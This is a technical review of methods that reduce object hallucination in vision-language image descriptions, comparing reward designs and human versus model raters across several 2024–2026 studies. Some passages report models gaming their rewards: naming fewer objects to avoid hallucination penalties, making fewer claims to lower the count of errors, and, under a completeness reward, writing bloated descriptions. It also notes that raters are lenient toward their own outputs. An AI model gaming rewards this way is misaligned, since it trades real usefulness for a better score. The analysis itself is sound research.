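Ordinary object labels record only some of what is present. If the labels for the kitchen photograph don't include a kettle, a program can't determine whether the kettle is absent or the annotator skipped it, so a true statement about it gets no reward. In work published in September 2026, Long and colleagues built DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence), a data set that records absent objects as well as present ones, so that training can also reward true statements.

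GPT-5.5 grouped the things the researchers' model tended to mention into a draft list, which the researchers revised by hand to 160 kinds of object. They also compiled 894 alternative names so that a program can match different words for the same object. Qwen3.6-27B then answered a yes-or-no question about each kind of object in each of 5,000 COCO photographs, for a total of 800,000 questions. On average, a photograph contains 10.75 of the listed objects.

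The researchers instructed Qwen to count an object as absent when unsure. For objects that caused confusion, they wrote longer rules, such as a page on how to tell a chair from a bench. They then checked 30 randomly chosen photographs for each object. If they found a mistake, they revised the rules, had Qwen label the object again and checked a new sample, repeating this until a sample contained no mistakes.

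This check can miss wrong labels. If 5% of the labels for a kind of object are wrong, it has a 21% chance of passing a single check ($0.95^{30}$), and it may get several chances to pass. Nearly half of the objects appear in fewer than 100 of the 5,000 photographs. For an object that appears in 100, a random sample of 30 photographs has a 55% chance of including none that show it, and the check then only confirms that the object is absent where Qwen says it is.

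Counting doubtful objects as absent also discourages the model from mentioning small or half-hidden things that are in the image. When Peng and colleagues trained on labels from two detectors, ignoring doubtful objects worked better than counting them as hallucinated.

### One reward for each sub-sentence

The training method, SCAPO (Subsentence-level Credit Assignment for on-Policy Optimization), looks up each sub-sentence's objects in these lists. The general formula allows larger rewards for more objects, but the published settings cap them, which leaves four possible rewards:

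- −1 if the sub-sentence names any absent object
- +1 if it names no absent object and at least one real object for the first time
- 0 if it only repeats real objects
- −0.1 if it names no listed object

If each sentence of the kitchen description counts as one sub-sentence, the cat sentence gets −1 and the other five get +1. Training applies these scores directly to the words, making the seven in the cat sentence less likely and the other 42 more likely.

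GRPO gives every word of a description the same advantage. Suppose the model writes only two descriptions of the kitchen, the full one and "A woman stands at a kitchen counter", and the reward is the negative of the hallucination rate. The full description gets −10% and the short one 0%. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so all 49 words of the full description get an advantage of −1 and those of the short one get +1. Training then makes the model less likely to mention the apron, the kettle and the mugs, although it was right about them.

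SCAPO's training used eight descriptions of each photograph and went through the photographs eight times, for about 320,000 descriptions in total. At the $1.75 per description estimated for ViGoR, human ratings of them all would have cost about $560,000. Looking up the lists replaces that work, but the lists are not human judgements of sentences. SCAPO's results are therefore evidence about where to apply a reward rather than about human feedback.

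### SCAPO's results

Long and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several methods. GRPO, its variants DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and SCAPO all used the DOPA labels. DPO used whole responses by the same model, which Qwen3.6-27B had judged. These are the combined scores for accuracy and coverage on AMBER, a benchmark with its own object labels, and on COCO photographs:

| Training | AMBER | COCO, original labels | COCO, DOPA-style labels |
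|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 47.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

There are no separate AMBER figures for coverage and hallucination under GRPO, but coverage can be estimated from the combined score of 69.9. That score corresponds to coverage of about 54% if the model never hallucinated, or about 55% if it hallucinated at the untrained model's rate of 4.9%. Coverage was 64.0% before training, so it fell by nine or ten percentage points unless hallucinations increased.

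FaithScore, a test that isn't limited to listed objects, uses a language model to split each description into single facts and count them. The average number of facts in a detailed description fell from 41.6 before training to 31.7 with GRPO and 24.3 with DAPO, which confirms that the model said less, but a larger share of the facts were true. With SCAPO, accuracy also improved and the number of facts stayed about the same.

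The separate figures for SCAPO are:

| Labels | Hallucination rate before | After | Coverage before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 4.9% | 4.8% | 64.0% | 73.2% |
| COCO, original | 15.1% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 73.7% |
| COCO, DOPA-style | 11.8% | 9.4% | 50.5% | 69.6% |

Most of the improvement, and nearly all of it on AMBER, is in coverage. If the test photographs contain as many listed objects as the training photographs, the untrained model mentioned about 5.4 real objects and 0.73 invented ones per photograph, and the trained model about 7.5 and 0.78. The hallucination rate fell because the trained model named more real objects. This helps a reader who wants a full description, but they would still find about as many invented objects per photograph.

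### Is it the reward or where it applies?

Unlike ordinary GRPO, SCAPO rewards coverage and applies each reward locally. Long and colleagues separated these two differences by trying different rewards for whole descriptions. Penalizing only hallucinations cut their rate to 4%, but coverage collapsed. Using the combined score as the reward increased coverage but raised the hallucination rate to 17%. They do not say which reward produced GRPO's 69.9 on AMBER, but the loss of facts fits a penalty on hallucinations alone. If so, part of the gap to SCAPO's 82.8 comes from rewarding coverage rather than splitting the description.

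Rewarding each object mention separately didn't work either, because hallucinations and coverage both rose erratically. The researchers think this breaks up units of meaning.

Other studies have improved accuracy without losing coverage by giving one reward to the whole description. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, also warn that a model can exploit a penalty on wrong objects by naming fewer objects. Their reward combines the accuracy and coverage of objects in an F1 score, much like the combined score above. It reduced hallucination in InstructBLIP by up to 41% on COCO, and they report that the model maintained its coverage. One of their examples still shows a kind of caution. The trained model describes a skier, then adds that nobody else is visible and that the snow creates a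 "serene and focused atmosphere". These remarks name no new object, so a reward based on objects is unlikely to penalize them.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, used a reward that covers all kinds of facts. A model compares the description with a reference description and checks any differences against the image. If the reference mentions a fern where the description has a cat, and the image shows a fern, the description loses points for correctness. If it leaves out the kettle, it loses points for completeness. GRPO then applies one total to the whole text. The ablations, on the benchmark DecapBench, show what each part does for Qwen3-VL-8B:

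| Reward | Precision (accuracy of stated facts) | Recall (coverage of reference facts) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| Correctness and completeness | 87.8 | 58.8 |
| Without completeness | 87.9 | 55.3 |
| Without correctness | 87.0 | 58.6 |

Without the completeness part, recall stayed almost where it started, whereas coverage fell sharply in Long and colleagues' experiment. The incentive to say less therefore doesn't always have a large effect, and a single reward for the whole text can improve both accuracy and coverage.

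Putting too much weight on completeness makes descriptions longer than most readers would want. After a second round of training, VCap's descriptions averaged 1,511 words, against 372 for GPT-5.4 and 497 for Seed 2.0 Pro. On 500 images, people confirmed 4,137 omissions and 494 false statements in VCap's descriptions. Seed 2.0 Pro's descriptions, about a third as long, had 4,289 omissions and 442 false statements.

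### Ablations and limits

The objects a model learns to mention depend on the list used in training. When Long and colleagues trained with SCAPO on COCO's original labels, coverage of those labels rose from 64.3% to 78.8%, more than it did when they trained with DOPA. But coverage of the larger DOPA vocabulary rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. Training with DOPA probably has the same limitation for things outside its 160 objects. If hooks are not on the list, a true sentence that mentions only hooks gets the same −0.1 as a remark about the atmosphere.

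Because the lists leave out attributes, the model could drop colours, materials and numbers without losing any reward. The number of facts in FaithScore stayed steady, which suggests that this did not happen on a large scale, though the model could still have replaced attributes with extra objects.

The researchers also changed parts of the reward and tested the results on MMHal-Bench. Without training, 39.6% of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 33.3% with the full method. Giving the full reward for repeated objects resulted in 37.5%, and dropping the penalty for sub-sentences without objects resulted in 34.4%. Letting true mentions offset a false one in the same sub-sentence also resulted in 33.3%. The benchmark has 96 questions, so the variants differ from the full method by at most four answers. The test also provides little evidence about how much long descriptions cover.

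Nearly all the experiments used one model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The gains were smaller on a second model, Qwen3-VL. Its combined score on AMBER rose from 76.0 to 78.8, less than half the gain for Qwen2.5-VL.

### What annotators could add

Annotators who have just checked every sentence against the photograph are in a good position to notice what is missing. Yan and colleagues asked annotators to note omissions and rate the level of detail, but they do not report testing what either label contributed. Their published prompt for the reward model covers only accuracy.

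A list of missing elements wouldn't have to be complete to be useful. Lu and colleagues make this argument for short reference descriptions. Suppose a photograph contains $N$ facts, a description states $c$ of them correctly, and a reference contains $m$ facts chosen at random. The chance that the description includes all $m$ is

$$P=\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{c-i}{N-i}.$$

With $N=20$ and $m=3$, a description with 10 correct facts passes 11% of the time, and one with 15 passes 40% of the time. Covering more facts therefore raises the pass rate, even though the reference has only three. People would not choose those three at random. They would mention the fern before the hooks, which may be an advantage, because the model would learn which omissions readers notice.

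Annotators could also list the objects in a photograph instead of judging text. COCO's original labels came from people, so SCAPO's run on those labels partly tests this. In that run, coverage on AMBER rose from 64.0% to 66.1% and hallucinations fell from 4.9% to 4.6%, so the model's descriptions became slightly more complete and slightly more accurate. A longer list would take more work. At two seconds per answer and $15 an hour, people could answer all 800,000 of DOPA's questions in about 440 hours for $6,700, though hard cases such as half-hidden objects would take longer.

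The best evidence that feedback on omissions works comes from text, where Wu and colleagues trained with a separate reward model for completeness and got more complete answers. For image descriptions, the obvious experiment is to train one model on sentence ratings alone and another on the same ratings plus the missing elements, then compare their coverage. Yan and colleagues have released their annotations, which should make this fairly easy to try.

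## Replacing or assisting human raters with models

Several of the experiments above used models as raters. ChatGPT and LLaVA-1.5 labelled the training data for FGAIF, and Qwen3.6-27B answered the 800,000 questions used to build DOPA's object lists. An automatic rater (a model or object detector that judges parts of a description in place of a person) can label far more text than human annotators, but its mistakes also enter the training data.

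### The case for models and the case for people

One argument for automatic raters is that they cost less. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, put the cost of 16,000 preference pairs at $4,800 with human annotators, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $600 with their own pipeline. The human figure is $0.30 per pair, the same price Sun and colleagues paid for comparisons of whole responses. Sentence-level ratings cost more. At the $1.75 per description estimated for ViGoR, rating 16,000 descriptions would cost $28,000, so automatic raters may save more on part-by-part labels than Xiao and colleagues suggest.

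The other argument for model raters is that labels go out of date as the model being trained changes. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore collected new labels on that model's outputs in each of four rounds of training, which took 48 hours on eight GPUs for their smaller model. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $770. Hiring annotators again for every round would cost much more and take weeks.

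Several of the same researchers had argued for human feedback about half a year earlier, in the RLHF-V paper. Yu and colleagues attributed hallucination to a lack of such feedback and argued that human-labelled data could counter the false statements in model-written training data. In their evaluation, even GPT-4V hallucinated in 45.9% of its responses, so it was not an obvious choice of judge.

The underlying concern is that a model used as a rater may not be independent of the model in training. If it makes the same mistakes, it will approve them, and more labels won't help. Human annotators also miss errors, but not because they learned from the same text as the model.

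### Training a detector and rewriting the errors

Xiao and colleagues use an expensive model for a small set of labels and cheaper models for the rest. Their method, HSA-DPO (hallucination severity-aware DPO), has five steps:

1. The model to be improved describes photographs in detail and answers questions that require reasoning.
2. GPT-4 and GPT-4V check each sentence. For every error they give a type (object, attribute or relationship), a reason, and a severity from 1 for a minor detail to 3 for an invention that changes how a reader understands the scene.
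3. An open vision-language model trains on these labels and becomes the detector.
4. The detector lists the errors in new responses, and LLaVA rewrites the responses using the list.
5. Each original and its rewrite form a pair for DPO.

The second step still uses human annotations. To check descriptions, GPT-4 receives a written list of the objects in the photograph and their positions from Visual Genome, a data set that crowdworkers annotated.

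As in Xu and colleagues' loss, a severity score multiplies the rejected text's side of the comparison. Here it is the average over the text's $T$ sentences,

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the severity of the error in sentence $j$, or 0 if the sentence is correct. If the cat in the kitchen description counts as 2, then $S=2/6\approx 0.33$. Plain DPO corresponds to $S=1$, so for a mostly accurate description the penalty is weaker than usual, not stronger. With $S$ below 1, training can also lower the loss by making the words that both versions share more likely, which may do some good because most of them are true.

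These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Training | Responses naming an absent object (Object HalBench) | Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | Coverage (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| Overall feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
| Detector, rewriting and plain DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| Detector, rewriting and severity weights | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

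Hallucination rates fell by 89% and 63%, although the abstract gives smaller reductions. Nearly all of the benefit depends on the detector. Training on LLaVA's rewrites barely helped when it had no list of errors to work from. The severity weights made a difference of only about four responses in 300 on Object HalBench.

Sentence-level feedback reduced hallucinations much more than overall feedback from GPT-4V did. However, the descriptions' coverage fell by 3.7 percentage points with the full method, whereas it rose by 2.6 with overall feedback, so some of the gain in accuracy probably came from leaving things out.

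The detector also did better than GPT-4V on a test set that Xiao and colleagues labelled by hand, with an F1 of 88.2 against 74.4. GPT-4V found 98.7% of the hallucinated segments, but about 40% of the segments it flagged contained no hallucination. The detector was more selective, even though it learned partly from GPT-4V's labels. It also identified the type of error correctly more often (74.3% against 40.6%). Training with HSA-DPO helped least with errors about relationships and actions, which Xiao and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of such errors in the training pairs.

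### Checking one claim at a time

RLAIF-V needs neither a proprietary model nor a specially trained detector. It makes the rater's task easier instead:

1. The model in training answers the same prompt several times with the same settings, so the answers differ in content more than in style.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. It turns every claim into a yes-or-no question, and an open vision-language model answers the question from the image.
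4. A program counts the claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes". The answer with fewer such claims becomes the preferred text.
5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, then writes new answers for the next round.

For the kitchen description, the rater would get questions such as "Is there a cat on the windowsill?" and "Is the apron green?". If it rejects two claims about the cat, a second description whose only error is a fourth mug would be preferred, because it has only one rejected claim. The rater judges single claims, but training uses those judgements only to choose between whole answers, so the true sentence about the apron is still part of the rejected answer.

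Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with a larger model, LLaVA-NeXT, as the rater. They also trained OmniLMM, a model with 12 billion parameters, with OmniLMM itself as the rater. People then checked the responses to the 146 requests from the RLHF-V evaluation:

| Model | Responses with a hallucination before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, rated by LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 44.5% |
| OmniLMM, rated by itself | 52.7% | 35.6% |

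LLaVA-NeXT's own responses contained a hallucination 53.4% of the time, so LLaVA-1.5 ended up more accurate than its rater. This can happen because answering one question about an image is easier than writing a whole paragraph about it without a mistake. OmniLMM's result also weakens the argument about independence, since a model can evidently detect some of its own errors when it considers them one by one, though not those it would repeat when asked directly.

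Counting wrong claims rewards a model for making fewer claims. To limit this, the researchers dropped pairs with very short preferred answers until the preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than one word on average. They did not measure coverage, because they used only AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

Their most useful experiment compares ways of rating. People judged whether the preferred answer in each pair was at least as good as the rejected one, and the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 on each set of pairs:

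| Rater and method | Pairs that people agreed with | Responses naming an absent object after training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4V, existing feedback data | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| OmniLMM, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, one overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |

Without any of this training, the rate was 54.5%. The two LLaVA-NeXT rows differ only in how the rater judged the answers, so they compare part-by-part and overall feedback more cleanly than any of the studies with human raters. The result may not apply to people, though, because a person who gives an overall rating can look for errors first, while a model asked for a single score may not.

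RLAIF-V also did better than human corrections. On the same prompts, LLaVA-1.5 named an absent object in 10.1% of responses after training on automatic feedback and in 28.5% after training on the RLHF-V corrections. But the automatic feedback was on LLaVA-1.5's own answers, while the corrections were to answers from other models, which make different errors. A third version was trained to prefer the human-corrected texts over LLaVA-1.5's own flawed answers and reached 25.7%. This suggests that unfamiliar text was a large part of the problem. Showing that models judge better than people would have required human corrections of LLaVA-1.5's answers.

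Combining human and automatic feedback worked better than using automatic feedback alone. Preference pairs from OmniLMM's first round also reduced hallucination in four other models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself, so fresh labels were not always necessary.

### Testing raters against human labels

The improvements after training show that automatic labels are good enough to help older models. Saito and colleagues tested the raters themselves against the human labels in HalDec-Bench. Each rater received an image and one sentence and scored the sentence's correctness from 0 to 100.

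They summarised the results with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If $s^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen correct sentence and $s^-$ that of a randomly chosen incorrect one, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+=s^-),$$

usually multiplied by 100. A rater that always scores correct sentences higher gets 100, and one that guesses gets 50. No cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect" is needed, so a generous rater can do as well as a strict one if both put the sentences in the same order.

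The columns show whose descriptions the raters judged, and the average covers eight models' descriptions:

| Rater | ShareGPT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama 4 (400 billion parameters) | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
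| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (72 billion parameters) | 59.4 | 56.7 | 50.2 | 53.0 | 55.9 |

The best raters do well on ShareGPT's descriptions but much worse on those by the strongest models. No rater in the study scored above 62.2 on Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions. A developer trying to improve a leading model would get poor labels from these raters on the descriptions that also take annotators the most work.

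Automatic raters look better on older data sets. GPT-5-mini scored 85.4 on M-HalDetect, which contains only InstructBLIP's descriptions. On the same data, *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data* (Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx, 2024) found that GPT-4o classified sentences about as well as Gunjal and colleagues' reward model (weighted F1 of 79.6 and 78.4). GPT-4o had only one worked example in its prompt, while the reward model had been trained on thousands of human-labelled descriptions. Human labels had therefore already lost most of their advantage by 2024 for the errors of a 2023 model.

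LLaVA-NeXT's score is surprising, because a smaller version of it agreed with people on 96.7% of pairs in RLAIF-V. But the tasks differ: the rater in RLAIF-V judged one simple claim at a time, while a rater in HalDec-Bench scores a whole sentence of about 17 words. RLAIF-V also adds up many answers before comparing two texts, so some mistakes cancel.

A mediocre rater can be useful if a developer keeps only the sentences it is most confident about. The smaller Llama 4 model scored 67.8 when rating GPT-4o's sentences. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of sentences it rated highest, the share of incorrect ones fell from 8.2% to 5.0%. This method works for collecting clean training text, but not for finding the errors.

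### Where automatic raters go wrong

Models tend to be lenient when they rate their own output. As a rater, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 75.8 on every other model's descriptions and 54.2 on its own. Other raters also struggled with Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions, so leniency doesn't explain the whole gap. The individual scores are better evidence, because GPT-4o gave its own incorrect sentences higher marks than it gave Llama 4's. A model that mistook a fern for a cat when it wrote a description is likely to make the same mistake when it checks the description.

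GPT-4o and Llama 4 also gave higher scores to sentences from the start of a description, whether or not they were correct. The models were given each sentence on its own, so they couldn't have used its position directly. Saito and colleagues suspect that the models favour general opening sentences because these are so common in training data.

The language prior affects models when they rate descriptions as well as when they write them. Saito and colleagues paired each sentence with a random image and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to the sentence. Incorrect sentences were more probable on average than correct ones. The plausibility that leads a model to write a false statement may also lead a rater to accept it. Llama 4 still rated sentences from many models fairly accurately, so it must have used the image too.

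The raters were worst at catching errors about directions, such as which way a person is facing, and numbers, such as how many mugs are in an image.

Locating the wrong words in a sentence is even harder for models. Saito and colleagues gave four models, which did not include GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, sentences already known to be incorrect and asked them to mark the error. The best, the larger Llama 4, had 24.2% of its marks match a human-marked segment. A mark counted as a match if the words it shared with the human segment made up at least 30% of all the words in either. If an annotator marks "A black cat sleeps" and a model marks only "cat", they share one word out of four, or 25%, and the model gets no credit. Some of these failures are therefore disagreements about where the error starts and ends, which human annotators also have.

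Llama 4's AUROC rose by two to four points on most models' descriptions when it explained its reasoning before scoring. Averaging the scores from ten such attempts added another two to four points. Averaging the scores of two different models also helped in most cases, but on Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions the best combination still reached an AUROC of only 57.9. Giving the rater the preceding sentences as context did not clearly help.

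### Results with newer models

HalDec-Bench dates from March 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Two later studies tested some of them on related tasks.

*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on image descriptions from HalLoc. The model found 75.7% of the errors and also gave the right type for 60.9%. It found 85.4% of the object errors but only 64.2% of the relationship errors. GPT-4 had inserted these errors into the text, and they may be easier to spot than the mistakes a strong model makes by itself.

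In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese AI developer StepFun, gave even newer models a harder test. They used responses that StepFun's annotators had accepted or corrected. Most of the text is in Chinese. The models had to leave an acceptable response unchanged, or find the first wrong token in a faulty one and replace it as the annotator had.

| Model | Acceptable responses left alone | First error located | Error located and replaced as by the annotator |
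|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53.4% | 15.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.6% | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 15.8% |

People rarely agree on an exact token either, so the results in the last two columns are better than they look. When four annotators corrected the same 21 image descriptions, two of them chose the same position 31.0% of the time, and in 69.4% of those cases they also chose the same replacement. They therefore agreed on both about 21% of the time, not far above GPT-6's 15.8%. The comparison is rough because the 21 descriptions are a separate, very small sample.

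The first column is more worrying, because GPT-6 approved fewer than one in five of the responses that annotators had accepted. Some of its objections may be fair, since annotators can miss errors or let small faults pass. But a rater this strict would mark a lot of good text as wrong, and training would then penalise true statements. GPT-6 locates errors better than GPT-5.5, but this alone does not make it the better rater.

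### Making human labels go further

Some researchers use automatic labels so they need fewer human ones. Whitehead and colleagues at Scale AI train a detector first on errors they generate automatically, then on human labels.

The detector's training data starts as about 122,000 texts in which certain phrases are already linked to regions of an image. A program hides some of these phrases, and T5, a language model that can't process images, fills the gaps. Given "A ___ stands on the windowsill", it might produce "small vase". The new phrase fits the text but probably not the photograph, much like an error caused by the language prior. The detector then learns to mark the replaced phrases.

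For the second stage, the researchers used 500, 1,000 or 10,000 human-labelled descriptions from M-HalDetect. These are the detectors' F1 scores for finding and classifying segments:

| Base model | Training | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | Human labels only | 21.8 | 19.4 | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | Altered text first | 25.2 | 26.2 | 30.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | Human labels only | 22.8 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
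| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | Altered text first | 26.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion) | Human labels only | 23.8 | 24.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion) | Altered text first | 26.5 | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (13 billion) | Human labels only | 18.0 | 18.6 | 31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (13 billion) | Altered text first | 25.3 | 23.4 | 31.5 |

On average, the altered text added 4.3 points with 500 human-labelled descriptions, 4.9 with 1,000 and 0.6 with 10,000. It clearly helps a developer who has only a few labels. It doesn't replace further human labelling, because every detector with 10,000 labelled descriptions did better than any detector with 1,000. With only human labels, two of the base models scored lower with 1,000 descriptions than with 500, so differences of a point or two mean little.

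LLaVA-1.6's larger version scored 25.3 with 500 descriptions when the researchers trained it on the altered text before the human labels, but only 11.8 when they mixed the two. Results were also worse when they hid random stretches of text instead of phrases that refer to something visible. According to Yang and colleagues, *TLDR* (2024), a reward model that rates individual tokens, also learned from deliberately altered text.

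HalluScope goes further and takes all its new labels from a model. Jin and colleagues had Qwen3-VL answer questions from eight existing data sets, including M-HalDetect and RLHF-V. Gemini 3 Pro marked the errors in the wrong answers and inserted errors into the right ones. The researchers used the resulting set of nearly 30,000 labelled answers to train detectors with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The detectors mark each wrong segment, assign it one of twelve error types and explain what is wrong.

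On two sets of human-labelled responses, with an F1 score that gives credit for partly overlapping segments, the results were:

| Detector | RLHF-V | M-HalDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion), before training | 40.3 | 18.6 |
| HalluScope (8 billion) | 55.2 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.2 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 40.3 |

After training on Gemini 3 Pro's labels, a small open model judged image descriptions about as well as Gemini 3 Pro. This makes large-scale rating cheaper, but there is little evidence that the small model is the better judge. HalluScope's lead over the general models was much larger on mathematical and geometric problems.

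Jin and colleagues also used the detector's explanations as feedback without further training the model that received them. In each of four rounds, the model read what was wrong with its description and rewrote it. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from 33.3% to 20.5% on AMBER, while coverage stayed at about 51%. For Qwen3-VL, a newer model, the share fell only from 54.2% to 52.9%. Telling Qwen3-VL only that its description might be wrong raised the share to 64.4%, so a specific error report appears safer than a general warning.

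### Speeding up human correction

onPanda keeps the human judgement and hands most of the writing to the model. The annotator reads a response until the first wrong token and clicks on it. The tool shows the 20 tokens that the model considered most probable at that point, and the annotator picks one or types another. The model then discards everything after the correction and continues from there.

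In the kitchen description, the annotator would stop at "black" in the fifth sentence and choose or type "potted" instead. The model might then continue with "fern stands on the windowsill". If the original description had later mentioned the cat's tail, that sentence would disappear too, without a separate correction.

Yang and colleagues compared three methods with three annotators and 21 image-description prompts:

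| Method | Median time | Mean time | Prompts with an acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking four responses | 336 s | 684 s | 11 of 21 |
| Editing a response by hand | 681 s | 711 s | 21 of 21 |
| Correcting tokens with onPanda | 330 s | 516 s | 21 of 21 |

The median time with onPanda was about half that for editing by hand, although the mean fell by only 27%. People preferred the onPanda version to the hand-edited one in 54.8% of pairs, so the faster method doesn't seem to have lowered quality. With 21 prompts, these differences are all imprecise estimates. Ranking took as long as correcting, but for ten prompts the annotator still had no good response at the end.

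The method also addresses the objection that corrected text is off-policy. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher for text the model is less likely to produce. Perplexity was 36% higher for the hand-edited texts than for the model's ordinary responses, and 0.9% higher for the texts made with onPanda.

The tool shades tokens by probability, and one annotator found that checking the improbable ones first saved time. However, the language prior can make a false statement highly probable, as Saito and colleagues found with Llama 4, so annotators who rely on the shading may miss these errors.

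StepFun's records also show how long corrections take at scale, which the RLHF-V paper does not report. StepFun's annotators spent 3,557 hours on 25,596 vision sessions, an average of 8.3 minutes each, and made about 2.3 corrections per session. The median session took only 1.65 minutes, so a minority of long sessions account for most of the hours. At $15 an hour, the average session would cost $2.08. That is close to $2.14, the price per correction at which 1,400 corrections would cost as much as Sun and colleagues' 10,000 comparisons. The tasks include more than image descriptions, and Yang and colleagues have not yet tested how much training on the corrections improves a model.

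People can work much faster if they only approve or reject what a model proposes. For *DreamRealm* (2026), twelve professional annotators judged whether a proposed response fitted each edited image. They handled 500 an hour, or one every 7.2 seconds, at 0.0568 yuan each (less than one US cent). They discarded doubtful cases, and reviewers then checked every group of related images. The work costs so little only because each decision is simple and the annotator never has to supply the right answer. But a quick yes-or-no check gives annotators little time to notice a subtle error in a long description.

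### What developers report using

Published accounts of released models include both approaches. *MiniCPM-V* (2024) describes a model small enough to run on a phone, trained with RLAIF-V's method. Llama 3 split the model's responses into claims, an open vision-language model checked them, and the developers trained on 6,000 pairs from 3,000 images. They chose this feedback because it is easy to scale and concerns the model's own responses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used a "no-RLHF version" of OmniLMM as a rater, which is indirect evidence that another version was trained on human feedback.

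The Qwen3-VL developers report using distillation from a stronger model, another method that takes its training signal from a model. StepFun, by contrast, still pays people for detailed corrections. Its annotators included 32 who worked on images, 42 who corrected responses to audio, and 24 who corrected the actions of AI agents. Together they made about 388,000 token-level corrections. In the responses they accepted, the model had written 97.0% of the tokens, while annotators had picked 2.1% from its suggestions and typed the other 0.9%. Yang and colleagues plan to train a model on these corrections to flag suspicious tokens for annotators and propose replacements.
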